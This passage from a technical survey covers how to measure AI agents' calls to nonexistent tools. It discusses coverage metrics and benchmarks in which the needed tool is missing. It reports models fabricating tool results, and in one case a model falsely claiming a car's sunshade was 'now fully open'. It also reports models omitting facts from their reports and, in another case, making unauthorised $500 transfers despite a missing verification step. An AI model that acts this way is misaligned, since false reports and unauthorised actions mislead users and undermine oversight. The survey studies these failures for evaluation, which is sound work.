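Real interfaces also change, time out and reject requests. *ToolMisuseBench*, a later benchmark from Sigdel and Baral, has 6,800 tasks with faults of this kind. They tested three scripted policies, which are ordinary programs rather than language models, on 1,000 test tasks. Each completed 25 percent of the tasks. Two of the scripts repaired their arguments after an error and recovered in about half of the tasks with timeouts or changed schemas. None completed any task with an authorization failure or a rate limit.

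A script that chooses from a fixed set of tools can't invent a tool name, so its unknown-tool rate is zero whether or not the interface reports its faults clearly. The benchmark's results illustrate how many failures can remain when invented names are impossible, but they don't show how language models would cope.

Adding a missing tool can cause new kinds of failure. In *MLToolBench*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave an agent that builds machine-learning models diagnostic tools drawn from a library of 67. The tools check for problems such as missing data, unbalanced categories and stalled training. Two models, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, each made 250 runs with the original tools and 250 with the diagnostic tools added. Two annotators then assigned each failed run one main cause.

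| Main cause of failure (runs out of 250) | Gemini, original | Gemini, tools added | Claude, original | Claude, tools added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong choice of tool or faulty call | 28 | 16 | 25 | 19 |
| Misread or misused a tool's output | 11 | 31 | 20 | 21 |
| Unnecessary or repeated calls | 19 | 25 | 10 | 33 |
| Ran out of steps or time | 19 | 14 | 23 | 13 |
| Other or uncertain | 10 | 11 | 10 | 8 |
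| All failed runs | 87 | 97 | 88 | 94 |

The models seemed to choose and call tools better with the larger set, but Gemini misused outputs nearly three times as often, and Claude's failures from unnecessary calls more than tripled. Both increases are too large to be plausibly due to chance. Total failures also rose, but only by ten and six runs out of 250, which could easily be random variation. The safest conclusion is that the added tools did not help these models overall.

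Success rates did improve when Yu and colleagues added a general guide on when to run a check, what evidence to look for and how to act on it. The rate rose from 61.2 to 68.4 percent for Gemini and from 62.4 to 68.8 percent for Claude, both above the rates with the original tools. The interface had lacked usage guidance, which is part of a good description, and the tool names the models called would not have revealed this.

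### How much a zero should change one's mind

Since both good and bad interfaces can produce a zero, the useful quantity is the ratio between their chances of doing so. Statisticians call this a likelihood ratio. By Bayes' rule, it converts the odds that an interface is well specified before the test into the odds after it:

odds after a zero = odds before × P(zero | well specified) / P(zero | poorly specified)

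The probabilities in this table are invented to show how the calculation works. The last two columns give the probability that the interface is well specified, given that the agent made no calls to nonexistent tools, for evaluators who initially put that probability at 50 and 20 percent.

| Test | P(zero), well specified | P(zero), poorly specified | Ratio | Starting from 50% | Starting from 20% |
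|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow tasks | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 60% | 27% |
| Broader tasks | 0.9 | 0.3 | 3 | 75% | 43% |
| Harness blocks unlisted names | 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 20% |

With narrow tasks, a rate of zero raises the probability that the interface is good from 50 percent to only 60 percent, because a poor interface would also score zero more often than not. Broader tasks give a poor interface more chances to fail, so a zero on them is stronger evidence of a good one. In practice, some good interfaces would probably fail them too. If a good interface's chance of scoring zero fell from 0.9 to 0.7, a zero on the broader tasks would raise the probability to 70 percent instead of 75. When the harness blocks unlisted tool names, every interface scores zero, so the result is not evidence of quality.

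The estimate made before testing matters as much as the test. Given the defects that Hasan and colleagues found, 20 percent may be a more realistic estimate than 50 of the chance that a randomly picked MCP server has a good interface. If we start from 20 percent, the interface is still more likely to be poor than good, even after a good result on the broader test.

An invented tool name can be stronger evidence about an interface's quality than the absence of one. Suppose that, on narrow tasks, a model invents at least one name with probability 0.1 if the interface is good and 0.4 if it is poor. If the two are equally likely at the start, seeing an invented name lowers the probability that the interface is good from 50 to 20 percent, while seeing none raises it only to 60 percent. This assumes that the evaluator has allowed for the model's prior expectations about tool names.

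Evaluators can estimate the probability for a poor interface by running the same tasks on a damaged copy of their own. For the office assistant, they might swap the descriptions of `read_file` and `search_docs`, or remove `search_docs`. If the rate stays at zero with the descriptions swapped, the zero on the original interface is no evidence that its descriptions are good. The renaming experiment by Qi and colleagues in effect tested names this way, and the models' errors increased sharply.

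A single likelihood ratio for "the interface" also hides differences between its properties. The ratio may be well above 1 for the supply of tools but very close to 1 for the bounds on arguments. Counting invalid and invented values would reveal more about those bounds. Anthropic uses its tool-calling metrics this way, suggesting that many invalid-argument errors may point to unclear descriptions, and that many redundant calls may point to badly chosen limits on how much a tool returns. When it launched a web search tool, it noticed that Claude was needlessly adding "2025" to queries, which biased the results. Anthropic fixed this by improving the tool's description. Every one of those searches was a valid call to a real tool, so counting calls to nonexistent tools would not have revealed the problem.

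### What invented names reveal

When the rate is above zero, the names themselves can be more useful to a developer than the rate. A model that calls `search_web` with the argument `query` has effectively described the tool it expected, including how to call it. Suppose the office assistant's developers test four models and find these names in their logs (the numbers are again invented):

| Invented name | Calls | Tasks | Models | Likely explanation |
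|---|---|---|---|---|
| `search_web` | 41 | 30 | 4 of 4 | The assistant needs a web search tool |
| `find_document` | 18 | 15 | 3 of 4 | `search_docs` needs a more recognisable name, or an alias |
| `apply_patch` | 60 | 2 | 1 of 4 | One model learned the name from another product |

Ranking the names of nonexistent tools by how many tasks and models they affected gives a better order of priority than ranking them by number of calls. The number of calls would put `apply_patch` first, although it affected only two tasks and one model.

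Developers have begun to build features that models invent, though the best-documented cases concern products and programming libraries, not agents' tools. *Adding a feature because ChatGPT incorrectly thinks it exists* (Holovaty, 2025) describes a case at Soundslice, a website that turns photographs of sheet music into music that users can play back and edit. Its error logs began to fill with screenshots of ChatGPT conversations containing guitar tablature in plain text. ChatGPT had been telling people to upload this tablature to Soundslice to hear it, but Soundslice had never supported the format. The company built an importer to meet the demand.

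The case at Instant, which makes a database for app developers, is closer to an invented tool name. *Gaslight-driven development*, on tonsky.me, reports that Instant used a single method, `tx.update`, both to add new records and to change existing ones. Language models kept calling a `create` method that did not exist, and Instant eventually added it. Many human programmers would probably have expected the same method, since other databases commonly separate the two operations, so the invented name seems to have pointed to a real weakness in the design.

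In a discussion of *Adding a feature because ChatGPT incorrectly thinks it exists*, the programmer kragen describes looking for such weaknesses on purpose. Kragen has GPT-4 guess how a programming interface works instead of explaining it to the model, and sometimes changes the interface to match the guess. Kragen also shows the model existing code and treats a wrong explanation as a sign that the interface is confusing. This is one person's habit, but developers could do the same with a tool list before release, when names are still easy to change.

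Adding a tool is not always the right response to a name that models often invent. Models may keep calling `delete_file`, for example, when the developers left it out deliberately. In that case, an error message stating that the assistant cannot delete files would be better. Each added tool also makes the list longer and may overlap with an existing one. Anthropic warns that too many tools, or overlapping ones, can distract agents from efficient strategies.

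Holovaty had a more basic doubt about building the importer: "Should we really be developing features in response to misinformation?" A similar objection applies to tool interfaces, since developers may end up fitting them to the habits of one model. Lee and colleagues' method does this explicitly, choosing a separate set of names for each model.

Model behaviour also changes between generations. Guo, Dong and colleagues tested EasyTool, an older method of rewriting tool descriptions, and found that its descriptions did worse than the originals. They attribute this to its prompts, which its developers had optimised for models such as the original ChatGPT. Anthropic says that the effect of putting a group label at the start rather than the end of a tool's name also varies by model, and advises developers to test both.

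Fitting tools to a model is still often worthwhile. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* recommends building with tools that Claude already understands well, such as the command-line program Bash, which nobody designed for agents. A developer who uses only Claude loses little by following this advice. One who serves several models can keep a single set of tools and have the harness translate the names each model tends to use, but must then maintain the translations. Changes suggested by the calls of several unrelated models, such as Instant's `create`, are the safest to make permanent.

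Using the names that agents invent to improve an interface makes the rate a weaker measure of that interface. If developers add aliases and tools until their test tasks produce no calls to unknown tools, the final rate will be zero even if the interface is poor, because they kept making changes until it was. They need new tasks to find out whether the changes work more widely. Anthropic kept separate test sets for this reason when it used Claude to improve its internal tools.

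## How a narrow range of calls can produce a zero

Even a bad interface can have an unknown-tool rate of zero if the agent never meets a situation that would lead it to invent a tool name. For example, the agent may keep calling the same few familiar tools, or answer without calling any. It may also do nearly everything through one general tool, such as a shell, which runs any command the model writes.

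### Measuring coverage

Coverage means how much of the offered list, and how many kinds of situation, the recorded calls exercised. The simplest measure is the share of offered tools that the agent called at least once. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, a framework for testing agents, defines it as:

C_tool = |T_used| / |T|

Here T is the set of available tools and T_used is the set of tools the agent called during the test. The measure counts a tool called once the same as a tool called a thousand times, so it needs a second measure alongside it, such as the share of all calls that went to the tool called most often.

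The effective number of tools combines both kinds of information. If p_i is the share of calls that went to tool i, then:

N_effective = exp(−Σ p_i ln p_i)

The expression in brackets is the entropy of the distribution, a standard measure of how evenly it is spread. An effective number of 5 means the calls were as spread out as if the agent had used five tools equally often.

Suppose three agents each have 20 tools and make 1,000 calls, all with valid names.

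| Agent | Calls | Share of tools called | Share of calls to top tool | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 950 to one tool, 50 to another | 10% | 95% | 1.22 |
| B | 981 to one tool, 1 to each of the others | 100% | 98.1% | 1.16 |
| C | 50 to each tool | 100% | 5% | 20 |

For agent A, the entropy is −(0.95 ln 0.95 + 0.05 ln 0.05) = 0.199, and exp(0.199) = 1.22. Agent B called every tool, yet its calls were even more concentrated than agent A's, so the share of tools called is not enough to measure concentration.

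All three agents have an unknown-tool rate of zero, but only agent C has had repeated occasions to use every tool. Even for agent C, the evidence about any one tool is fairly weak, because by the 3/n rule, 50 independent occasions without an invented name leave an upper limit of about 6 percent on the rate of invented names. For agent A, the limit is 0.3 percent for its favourite tool and 6 percent for the other tool it used, and there is no evidence about the remaining 18. Lowering the limit to 1 percent for each of the 20 tools would take about 300 occasions per tool, or 6,000 calls.

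*VISTA* (2026), a toolkit that tests agents with simulated users, divides the entropy by its maximum, so that 0 means the agent used only one tool and 1 means it used all its tools equally often. Agent A would score 0.07. *VISTA* also measures how much the order of calls varies, because an agent can use all its tools equally often and still call them in a fixed order.

These figures describe only which tools an agent called. A tool that the agent calls many times with nearly identical arguments has still had little testing, which is why Bhardwaj separately measures whether calls included extreme values, such as empty lists or very long text. To estimate how many sequences of calls a test has missed, Bhardwaj borrows a formula from ecology:

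estimated total = d + f₁² / (2f₂)

Here d is the number of distinct sequences in the logs, f₁ the number that occurred once and f₂ the number that occurred twice. If the office assistant's logs contained 40 distinct sequences, 20 of which occurred once and 5 twice, the estimate would be 40 + 400/10 = 80, and the test would have covered about half of the assistant's distinct sequences.

No measure of calls to listed tools can show whether the agent ever needed an unlisted tool. Agent C could have an effective number of 20 without ever receiving a request that required one.

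### Concentration in real logs

Agents often make most of their calls to a few tools. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) provides the largest set of figures, from 432,510 tool calls collected during 43 developers' everyday use of Claude Code and Codex. *APEX-Harm* (2026), a safety test that uses simulated workplaces, counted 8,700 calls by Gemini 3.8 to eight MCP servers. *GenericAgent* (2026) compared Claude Code's calls with those of two other agents. The effective numbers in this table are calculated from the studies' published counts and shares.

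| Log | Tools or servers used | Share of calls to top three | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Zhu and colleagues) | 54 tools | over 80% | below 9 |
| Codex (Zhu and colleagues) | 31 tools | 95% | about 2 to 3 |
| Gemini 3.8 (*APEX-Harm*) | 8 servers | 95% | 1.8 |
| Claude Code (*GenericAgent*) | dozens offered | 83% | about 4 to 5 |

The Gemini runs are a real example of agent B's behavior. The model used all eight servers at least once, but made 87.6 percent of its calls to a single server, which executes code. The testers were attacking the agent in these runs, so its pattern of calls may differ in ordinary work.

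The most-used tools differ between the two sets of Claude Code figures. In the developers' everyday work, the top tools were Bash (a shell), Read and Edit. In *GenericAgent*, half of the calls went to a tool that starts another agent, and 22.1 percent went to one that fetches web pages. The tasks therefore affect the distribution at least as much as the tool list does, and a narrow set of tasks can make any agent appear to use only a few tools.

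A long tool list does not guarantee broad use. *LiveMCPBench* (Mo, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on 95 everyday tasks with a library of 527 tools. The average number of different tools per task ranged from 0.99 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 3.40 for Claude Opus 4. Even if no tool had come up in more than one task, Gemini 2.5 Pro could have called at most 18 percent of the library and Claude Opus 4 at most 61 percent. The true shares were probably much lower, since many tasks need similar tools. The models also had to search the library instead of seeing all of it, and each search returned five tools, so they were usually copying a name from a very short list.

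Pooling calls from several models can make coverage look broader than any one model's was. In *OSWorld-MCP*, Jia, Liao and colleagues (2025) offered 158 tools to agents that could also click and type on a screen. Jia and colleagues judged 133 of the tools useful, and five models together called 131 of those at least once. But the models could have reached that total even if none of them called more than 27 tools. Yu and colleagues avoid this problem in their tests of machine-learning agents by counting, for each task, how many of one model's five runs used a given category of tool.

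Training can also affect the range of tools a model calls. In the same tests, a model that Yu and colleagues rewarded only for the final result used two different tools in about nine calls per run. One trained with a method called SPICE used eight different tools in about 11 calls. The two models could have the same unknown-tool rate, but the second would have had more chances to get a name wrong.

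A narrow test also leaves parts of the harness untested. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (2026) examined developers' tests of the harness code that responds to a model's output. Of 165 decision points that handle tool actions, the tests exercised every outcome for 38 percent and never reached another 39 percent. If no test includes an invented tool name, the code that rejects one may not run until someone is using the agent.

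### Calling no tools

An agent that answers without calling a tool can't call a nonexistent one. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, tested 13 models on tasks with simulated calendar, weather, medical and shopping tools. A fixed rule marked a run as fabricated if the agent had received no output from any tool but its answer still reported a result as if it had. The rate ranged from 0 to 42.5 percent. Some of the results were:

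| Model | Runs with a tool call | Runs with a fabricated result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 99% | 0.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 86% | 10.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40% | 14.5% |
| Hermes 3 8B | 37% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 5% | 38.5% |

These are lower limits, because the rule missed about a third of the cases that a language-model judge flagged. Across the 13 models, the fabrication rate rose with the share of runs without a tool call (rank correlation 0.88). An agent that skips the tool call can also decline to answer or say what it intends to do, so skipping doesn't always lead to fabrication. GPT-4o-mini and Hermes 3 8B skipped tools about equally often, but Hermes fabricated results nearly three times as often.

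Gurram did not report how often the models invented tool names. Gemini 2.0 Flash called a tool in only 10 of its 200 runs. If every tool name in those 10 runs had been valid, its unknown-tool rate would have been zero, with an upper limit of about 26 percent of the runs with tool calls.

An earlier version of the study shows how such a result can mislead. In it, Gurram changed one argument in each agent's first tool call to see whether the error would spread to the answer. Gemini 2.0 Flash appeared to reject 95 percent of these errors because it had made hardly any calls for the software to alter.

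The harness caused much of this behaviour. The nine proprietary models made no tool call in 469 runs, but in 462 of those the model had tried to make one, writing an action and a final answer in the same output. The parser gave priority to the final answer, so the harness ended the run without carrying out the action. A count of executed calls would miss any invented tool name in that action. Qwen2.5-14B called tools in 61 percent of runs in this harness, but in 93.5 percent when Gurram used the model's native function-calling format.

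Models that skip tools often get low task scores. In *OmniGAIA* (2026), a benchmark that combines text, images, audio and video, models that made almost no tool calls also solved almost no tasks. But the score depends on how the evaluator marks the answers. In Gurram's study, a simple text-matching score gave Gemini 2.0 Flash 63.4 percent, because its answers mentioned the right city or event. A stricter check of the calls and the reported values gave it 5.6 percent. An evaluator who reports an unknown-tool rate should therefore also report the share of tasks with at least one executed call.

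### One general tool

Suppose the office assistant's developers replace its three tools with a single tool, `run_command`, which takes one argument, a line of text for the shell. The model wrongly believes that the company has a program for looking up policies, and generates this:

```json
{"name": "run_command", "arguments": {"command": "lookup_policy refunds"}}
```

The harness runs the call because the tool name is on the list and the argument is text, as the schema requires. The shell then returns a "command not found" error. The model has made the same mistake as when it called `lookup_policy` directly, but the invented name is now inside an argument, so a count of unknown-tool calls would not include it.

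Many agents now work largely through a shell. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of 11 coding agents, found systems with anything from a single shell tool to more than 109 tools. In Zhu and colleagues' logs, the two tools Codex used most were one that runs a command and one that sends input to a running command. Zhu and colleagues also point out that some benchmarks allow only a shell. In *PhysDesignBench* (2026), which sets engineering design problems, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 293 terminal calls per task and Fable averaged 76, while web tools averaged fewer than five.

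The best count of made-up details in call arguments comes from *StateMirror*, which examined runs by SWE-agent, a coding agent whose model can write shell commands and use special commands for searching and editing files. Of 120,801 calls, 9,595 (7.9 percent) relied on something that did not exist or was not true in the agent's environment. Two annotators checked each case and sorted it by what the model had wrongly assumed.

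| Wrong assumption about | Calls | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A file, path or working directory | 4,157 | 43.3% |
| A Python module, package or symbol | 4,023 | 41.9% |
| The arguments a tool accepts | 1,220 | 12.7% |
| The state of the editor, such as which file is open | 191 | 2.0% |
| The version of a program | 4 | 0.04% |

About 85 percent of these calls involved files, paths, modules or symbols. In one example, the model tried to import `DVC` from `dvc`, a package that exists but contains nothing called `DVC`. The errors in a tool's arguments could also occur with a valid tool name. In one, the model tried to search lines 100 to 1,200 of the open file with `search_file "ClassDef" 100 1200`. The command expects a file name after the search term, so it looked for a file called `100`.

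There was no separate category for tool names that were not on the list. Even if every error in the arguments category had been an invented tool name, the unknown-tool rate would have been only 1.0 percent of all calls. The rate of calls that referred to something nonexistent or untrue was about eight times that.

After one of these errors, the agent took a median of three more steps and 22,400 tokens to run a corrected command, and in 30.3 percent of cases it never ran one. Software could have caught many of the errors by checking whether a file or module existed before running the command. The study's detector did this in a median of 1.5 milliseconds. In a test set of 2,508 calls, 94 percent of its warnings were correct, and it found 72 percent of the bad calls. An evaluator could use a similar check to report a rate of invalid references alongside the unknown-tool rate.

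Names inside commands may be harder to get right than tool names because the model often has no list to copy from. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, asked five models nearly 200,000 programming questions and checked the software packages they mentioned against the public Python and JavaScript registries. Depending on the model, 3.6 to 5.0 percent of the mentions were of nonexistent packages, and all five models invented 104 of the same names. The models were answering questions rather than running commands, so the rate for agents could differ. But if an agent put such a name into an install command, the tool call would still be valid.

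A general tool can be something other than a shell. The agent in *LiveMCPBench* used one action to search for tools and another, `execute`, to run them. The model seems to have passed the real tool's name to `execute` as part of the input. Mo and colleagues list incomplete tool names among the agents' errors, but a check of the outer call would have found only the valid name `execute`.

### When narrow use is efficient

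An agent that uses few tools may not need more. If an agent has only four tools, its effective number can't exceed 4, but four well-chosen tools may make a better interface than a hundred. The developers of Pi hold this view. According to *Harness Engineering*, they built seven tools and offer four by default. The agent in *GenericAgent* has a similarly small set, and it made fewer calls and used fewer tokens than the larger systems in the comparison. A shell also suits many jobs, since one command can search a thousand files.

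Narrow tool use looks less favourable in *LiveMCPBench*, where models that used more different tools per task tended to succeed more often, with a rank correlation of about 0.77 across the 12 models. Claude Sonnet 4 used 2.71 different tools per task and succeeded in 79 percent of tasks, while Gemini 2.5 Pro used 0.99 and succeeded in 41 percent. This doesn't show that using more tools causes success, because stronger models may be better at both finding tools and finishing tasks. Claude Opus 4 used the most tools and did slightly worse than Sonnet 4.

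An evaluator can distinguish efficient tool use from merely narrow use by writing down in advance what each task requires. *Lightweight Tool Probing* (2026) lists each task's mandatory conditions and the calls that would satisfy them. A run gets credit for a condition if an accepted call returned a usable result, and a stricter score also checks the arguments. An agent that meets every condition with two tools is efficient. If the office assistant searches for the refund policy five times and never emails Dana, it has left part of the task undone.

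Comparing results with and without the neglected tool also helps. In *CodeCompass* (2026), the instructions told a coding agent that, before editing any file, it should call a tool that describes a program's structure. In 51 of 88 trials, the agent never called it. Those trials scored an average of 80.2 percent, about the same as without the tool, while the trials that used it averaged 99.5 percent. Ignoring the tool was probably a mistake in many of these cases. However, the agent decided when to use it, so the two groups of trials may have differed in difficulty. Requiring the call in a random half of the trials would settle this.

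Jia and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by running the same computer tasks with and without their tools. With a limit of 15 steps, OpenAI's o3 completed 8.3 percent of tasks without the tools and 20.4 percent with them, which shows that the tools were worth using. But even the best agent chose correctly whether to use a tool and then completed the task in only 36.3 percent of cases. The remaining cases include both poor choices about tools and ordinary failures.

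The most direct test is to change the agent's tasks. Bhardwaj's framework looks for tools that the agent has not used and generates tasks that should require them. If the agent then calls each of those tools by its correct name, there is much stronger evidence that the interface is clear. An evaluator can also remove the tool the agent uses most. Suppose the office assistant had a shell tool, `run_command`, as well as its three original tools, and had used the shell for everything. Without it, the assistant might switch to `search_docs` and `send_email` without difficulty, or it might keep calling `run_command` and start inventing other names. The evaluator would learn more about the three original tools from either result than from any number of error-free shell calls.

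## What models do when the tool they need is missing

In a missing-tool test, an evaluator removes a tool that the task needs and checks whether the model invents one. The harness may offer the model no tools at all, or distractors, which are tools that cannot do the task.

### Five kinds of response

Suppose the office assistant loses `search_docs` but keeps `read_file` and `send_email`. A user asks it to find the refund period in the company's policy and email it to Dana, without saying where the policy is. The assistant might respond in any of these ways:

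| Response | Example | Unknown-tool call? |
|---|---|---|
| Admits the gap | "I have no way to search the company's documents" | No |
| Asks for help | "Which file contains the refund policy?" | No |
| Misuses a tool it has | `read_file` on an unrelated file, then an email to Dana based on it | No |
| Invents a tool | `lookup_policy` | Yes |
| Invents a result | "The refund period is 30 days", with no search | No |

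Three of the five responses are bad, and only one of those three raises the unknown-tool rate.

Some responses are hard to classify, such as trying `read_file` on a likely path like `policies/refunds.md` and telling the user if the file isn't there. *UniACE* (2026), a framework for evaluating agents, gives credit for a valid workaround like this, and for finishing part of a task and explaining what was left undone. It gives no credit for using an unrelated tool or for saying nothing about the missing capability.

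Developers of ordinary benchmarks usually filter out tasks that an agent can't complete. This makes sense for comparing how well agents complete tasks, but it means the benchmarks seldom include cases where a needed tool is missing. For example, in *From Knowing to Acting*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2026) built 1,076 tasks to test whether agents know when they need tools. A program first checked that each tool name in the planned solution matched a real tool. GPT-5 then attempted the tasks, and the researchers kept only those in which every call succeeded and the answer was right.

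The effect on the unknown-tool rate is easy to write down. Let g be the share of tasks that need a missing tool. Let r_present be the share of other tasks in which the agent invents a tool, and r_missing the share of tasks with a gap in which it does. Then:

overall rate per task = (1 − g) × r_present + g × r_missing

If every task is solvable, g is zero and r_missing doesn't affect the score, so an agent that invented a tool whenever one was missing would score the same as one that never did.

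Ordinary scoring can also penalise the right response. Gurram compared a rule-based check of agents' runs with the verdicts of three human annotators, who judged from task descriptions alone. The check and the annotators disagreed on 18 runs. In four of these, the agent correctly refused to book an occupied slot or cancel an event that did not exist, and the annotators marked it wrong. In eight others, the agent ran no tool but described a plausible result, and the annotators accepted it.

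### Asking models whether they have the right tools

ToolBeHonest, a 2024 benchmark, was an early test of whether models recognise tasks they can't solve. The leading models of the time scored only 37 to 45 percent, according to *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

*Benchmarking Failures in Tool-Augmented Language Models* (Treviño, Contant and colleagues, 2025) followed with a larger set, FAIL-TALMs, which has 1,749 examples and 906 working tools. In 575 examples the model has everything it needs, in 599 the request lacks a detail, and in 575 a necessary tool is missing from the list. The researchers asked each model, "Do you have the right tools to complete the task?" The model could answer yes, no or "I don't know", and they counted either of the last two as noticing the missing tool.

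| Model | Correctly says it has what it needs | Notices a missing tool | Passes the task with the tool missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94% | 70% | 25% |
| Llama 70B | 99% | 36% | 7% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 6% | 28% |
| Qwen 72B | 94% | 3% | 15% |
| Llama 405B | 100% | 2% | 24% |
| Llama 8B | 100% | 2% | 11% |

Four of the six models answered yes almost regardless of which tools were listed. Larger models were not consistently better, since the largest Llama model detected no more missing tools than the smallest.

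Some of the wrong answers are defensible. In 261 of the examples, the missing tool did something a person could easily do without it, such as telling a random joke. GPT-4o passed 44 percent of these, so it often didn't need the tool. In the other 314 examples, the tool was much harder to replace, but GPT-4o detected that it was missing in only 9 percent of them, compared with 85 percent for Claude.

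A bigger limitation is that a model's answers may not match its behaviour. GPT-4o might answer that it has the right tools and then decline the task, or answer that it lacks them and invent one anyway. Later tests therefore observe behaviour directly.

### A car assistant with parts removed

*CAR-bench* (Kirmayr, Stappen and André, 2026) tested agents in a simulated car with 58 tools and 19 rules. In 90 tasks, it removed a tool, one of a tool's parameters, or part of a tool's result. Another language model, told what was missing, played the driver and judged whether the agent admitted that it was missing. To pass, the agent also had to follow the car's rules and make no invalid calls.

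They ran each task three times. The last column of this table is calculated from their figures.

| Model | Passed in a single run | Passed all three runs | Failed all three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 74% | 60% | 18% |
| GPT-5.2 | 74% | 57% | 19% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 63% | 52% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59% | 48% | 29% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning | 56% | 41% | 25% |
| GPT-4.1 | 39% | 31% | 55% |
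| Gemini 2.5 Flash, no reasoning | 37% | 32% | 48% |

GPT-5.2 was inconsistent on about a quarter of the tasks, passing in some runs and failing in others. One run in which the model handles a missing tool correctly is therefore weak evidence that it will do so again. General ability was also a poor guide to how well a model would handle these cases. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 80 percent of the ordinary tasks in all three runs, compared with 66 percent for GPT-5, but did worse than GPT-5 when something was missing.

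These scores combine the three kinds of removal, and Kirmayr and colleagues don't give a separate score for missing tools. The scores are also probably a little low. In a check of five GPT-5 runs, mistakes by the simulated driver were the only reason GPT-5 didn't have a perfect record on 8 of the 90 tasks.

A count of unknown-tool calls can miss failures caused by a missing tool. In one test, the car's rules allowed the sunroof to open only if the sunshade was open, and Kirmayr and colleagues had removed the sunshade tool. When a driver asked for the sunroof to be half open, GPT-4.1 called the sunroof tool twice, first at 100 percent and then at 50, and reported that the sunshade was "now fully open". Both calls had valid names and arguments, so the count would not include them.

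About 40 percent of the GPT-4.1 failures examined were false reports of this kind. GPT-5 more often left something out, which it did in about 70 percent of its failures. In one case, the rules required it to close any window open by more than 20 percent before turning on the air conditioning. It closed the driver's window but didn't mention that the position of a rear window was unknown.

### Newer models

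An agent that refused every request would get a perfect score on a test made up only of missing-tool tasks. Liu and colleagues prevent this by using 263 pairs of tasks. Each pair has one version that the agent should complete and another, with a single change, in which it should decline or ask. The agent passes a pair only if it handles both versions correctly, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero. An agent that acted at random with probability a would pass a(1 − a) of the pairs, or at most 25 percent.

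In one of their eight categories, the change leaves the agent without a tool that it needs. Some of the results for that category were:

| Model | Pairs passed | Held back, among pairs whose solvable version it completed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.7% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86.1% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.4% | 77.8% |
| GPT-5 | 72.8% | 85.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 54.4% | 68.3% |
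| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.9% | 52.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 40.5% | 46.4% |
| GPT-4o | 38.0% | 47.5% |

The missing-tool category was the easiest, with an average of 67 percent of pairs passed across 17 models. The hardest, in which the agent finds conflicting evidence, averaged 28 percent. The best models now seem to handle a plainly missing tool well, and their developers have since released stronger ones. Still, each category has at most 39 pairs, so even a model with a perfect score could have a failure rate of up to about 7 percent. Progress has also been uneven, with GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 both doing much worse than GPT-5.

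Liu and colleagues don't report how many failures involved an invented tool. Some of the failures they describe involved real tools. For example, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 acknowledged that a required verification step was missing, then made unauthorised transfers of $500 anyway.

The ranking of models depends on the test. *Close the Loop* (2025) lists scores for the missing-function tasks in the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a public comparison of how well models call tools. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 64.0 and GPT-5.2 scored 18.0, the reverse of their order in the car test. But GPT-5.2 also scored only 36.5 on the leaderboard's ordinary multi-turn tasks, compared with 81.0 for Claude, so much of its low score probably has nothing to do with missing functions.

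### The Reasoning Trap

*The Reasoning Trap*, first released in October 2025, argues that stronger reasoning tends to make models worse at noticing that a tool is missing.

Its benchmark uses 296 tools, with two requests for each. Two annotators checked the requests to remove any that a model could answer from its own knowledge. In the no-tool condition, the prompt contains no tools and the user names the one to use, for example by asking the model to find a restaurant's address with `get_restaurant_address`. In the distractor condition, the user describes a job without naming a tool, and the prompt contains one irrelevant tool. Another model, DeepSeek-R1, judges the responses and marks a hallucination if the tested model uses the missing tool, makes one up, uses the distractor or answers the question directly.

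The first comparison is between models that reason more and models that reason less. "R1-distilled" models learned from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length. The Qwen3 models have a reasoning mode that users can switch on or off.

| Model | Version | No tool | Distractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Ordinary | 34.8% | 54.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | R1-distilled | 74.3% | 78.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Ordinary | 62.5% | 99.7% |
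| Llama-3.1-8B | R1-distilled | 96.3% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B | Reasoning off | 4.1% | 36.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | Reasoning on | 5.4% | 56.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | Reasoning off | 5.1% | 46.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | Reasoning on | 8.8% | 50.7% |

The rate rises with reasoning in all eight comparisons, but some of the gaps are small. For Qwen3-8B with no tools, it rises from 4.1 to 5.4 percent of 296 responses, or from about 12 to 16. If the two modes are treated as separate samples, only one of the four Qwen3 gaps is clearly too large to be chance. That is the 8B model's distractor score, which rises from about 107 responses to 168. The distilled models have much larger gaps but are less suitable comparisons. DeepSeek built its distilled 7B model from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, so it differs from the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B in more than its reasoning.

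The difference between model generations is larger than most of these gaps. With no tools, Qwen2.5-7B hallucinated in 34.8 percent of responses, and Qwen3-8B did so in about 5 percent, with or without reasoning.

The training experiments are stronger evidence, because they start from a single model, Qwen2.5-7B. The first used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, on tasks that require tools. The model's hallucination rate rose along with its score on those tasks. Training on school mathematics problems, which involve no tools, also raised the rate. This suggests the model was not merely learning to call tools all the time.

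A further experiment trained two versions of the model on the tool tasks. One had to write out its reasoning before acting, and the other called tools directly. The table also includes two attempts to repair the version that reasoned. The reward measures success on the tool tasks.

| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | No tool | Distractor | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
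| Trained to call tools directly | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| Trained to reason, then call tools | 90.2% | 100% | 0.45 |
| Same, told not to use tools it lacks | 87.5% | 98.9% | 0.44 |
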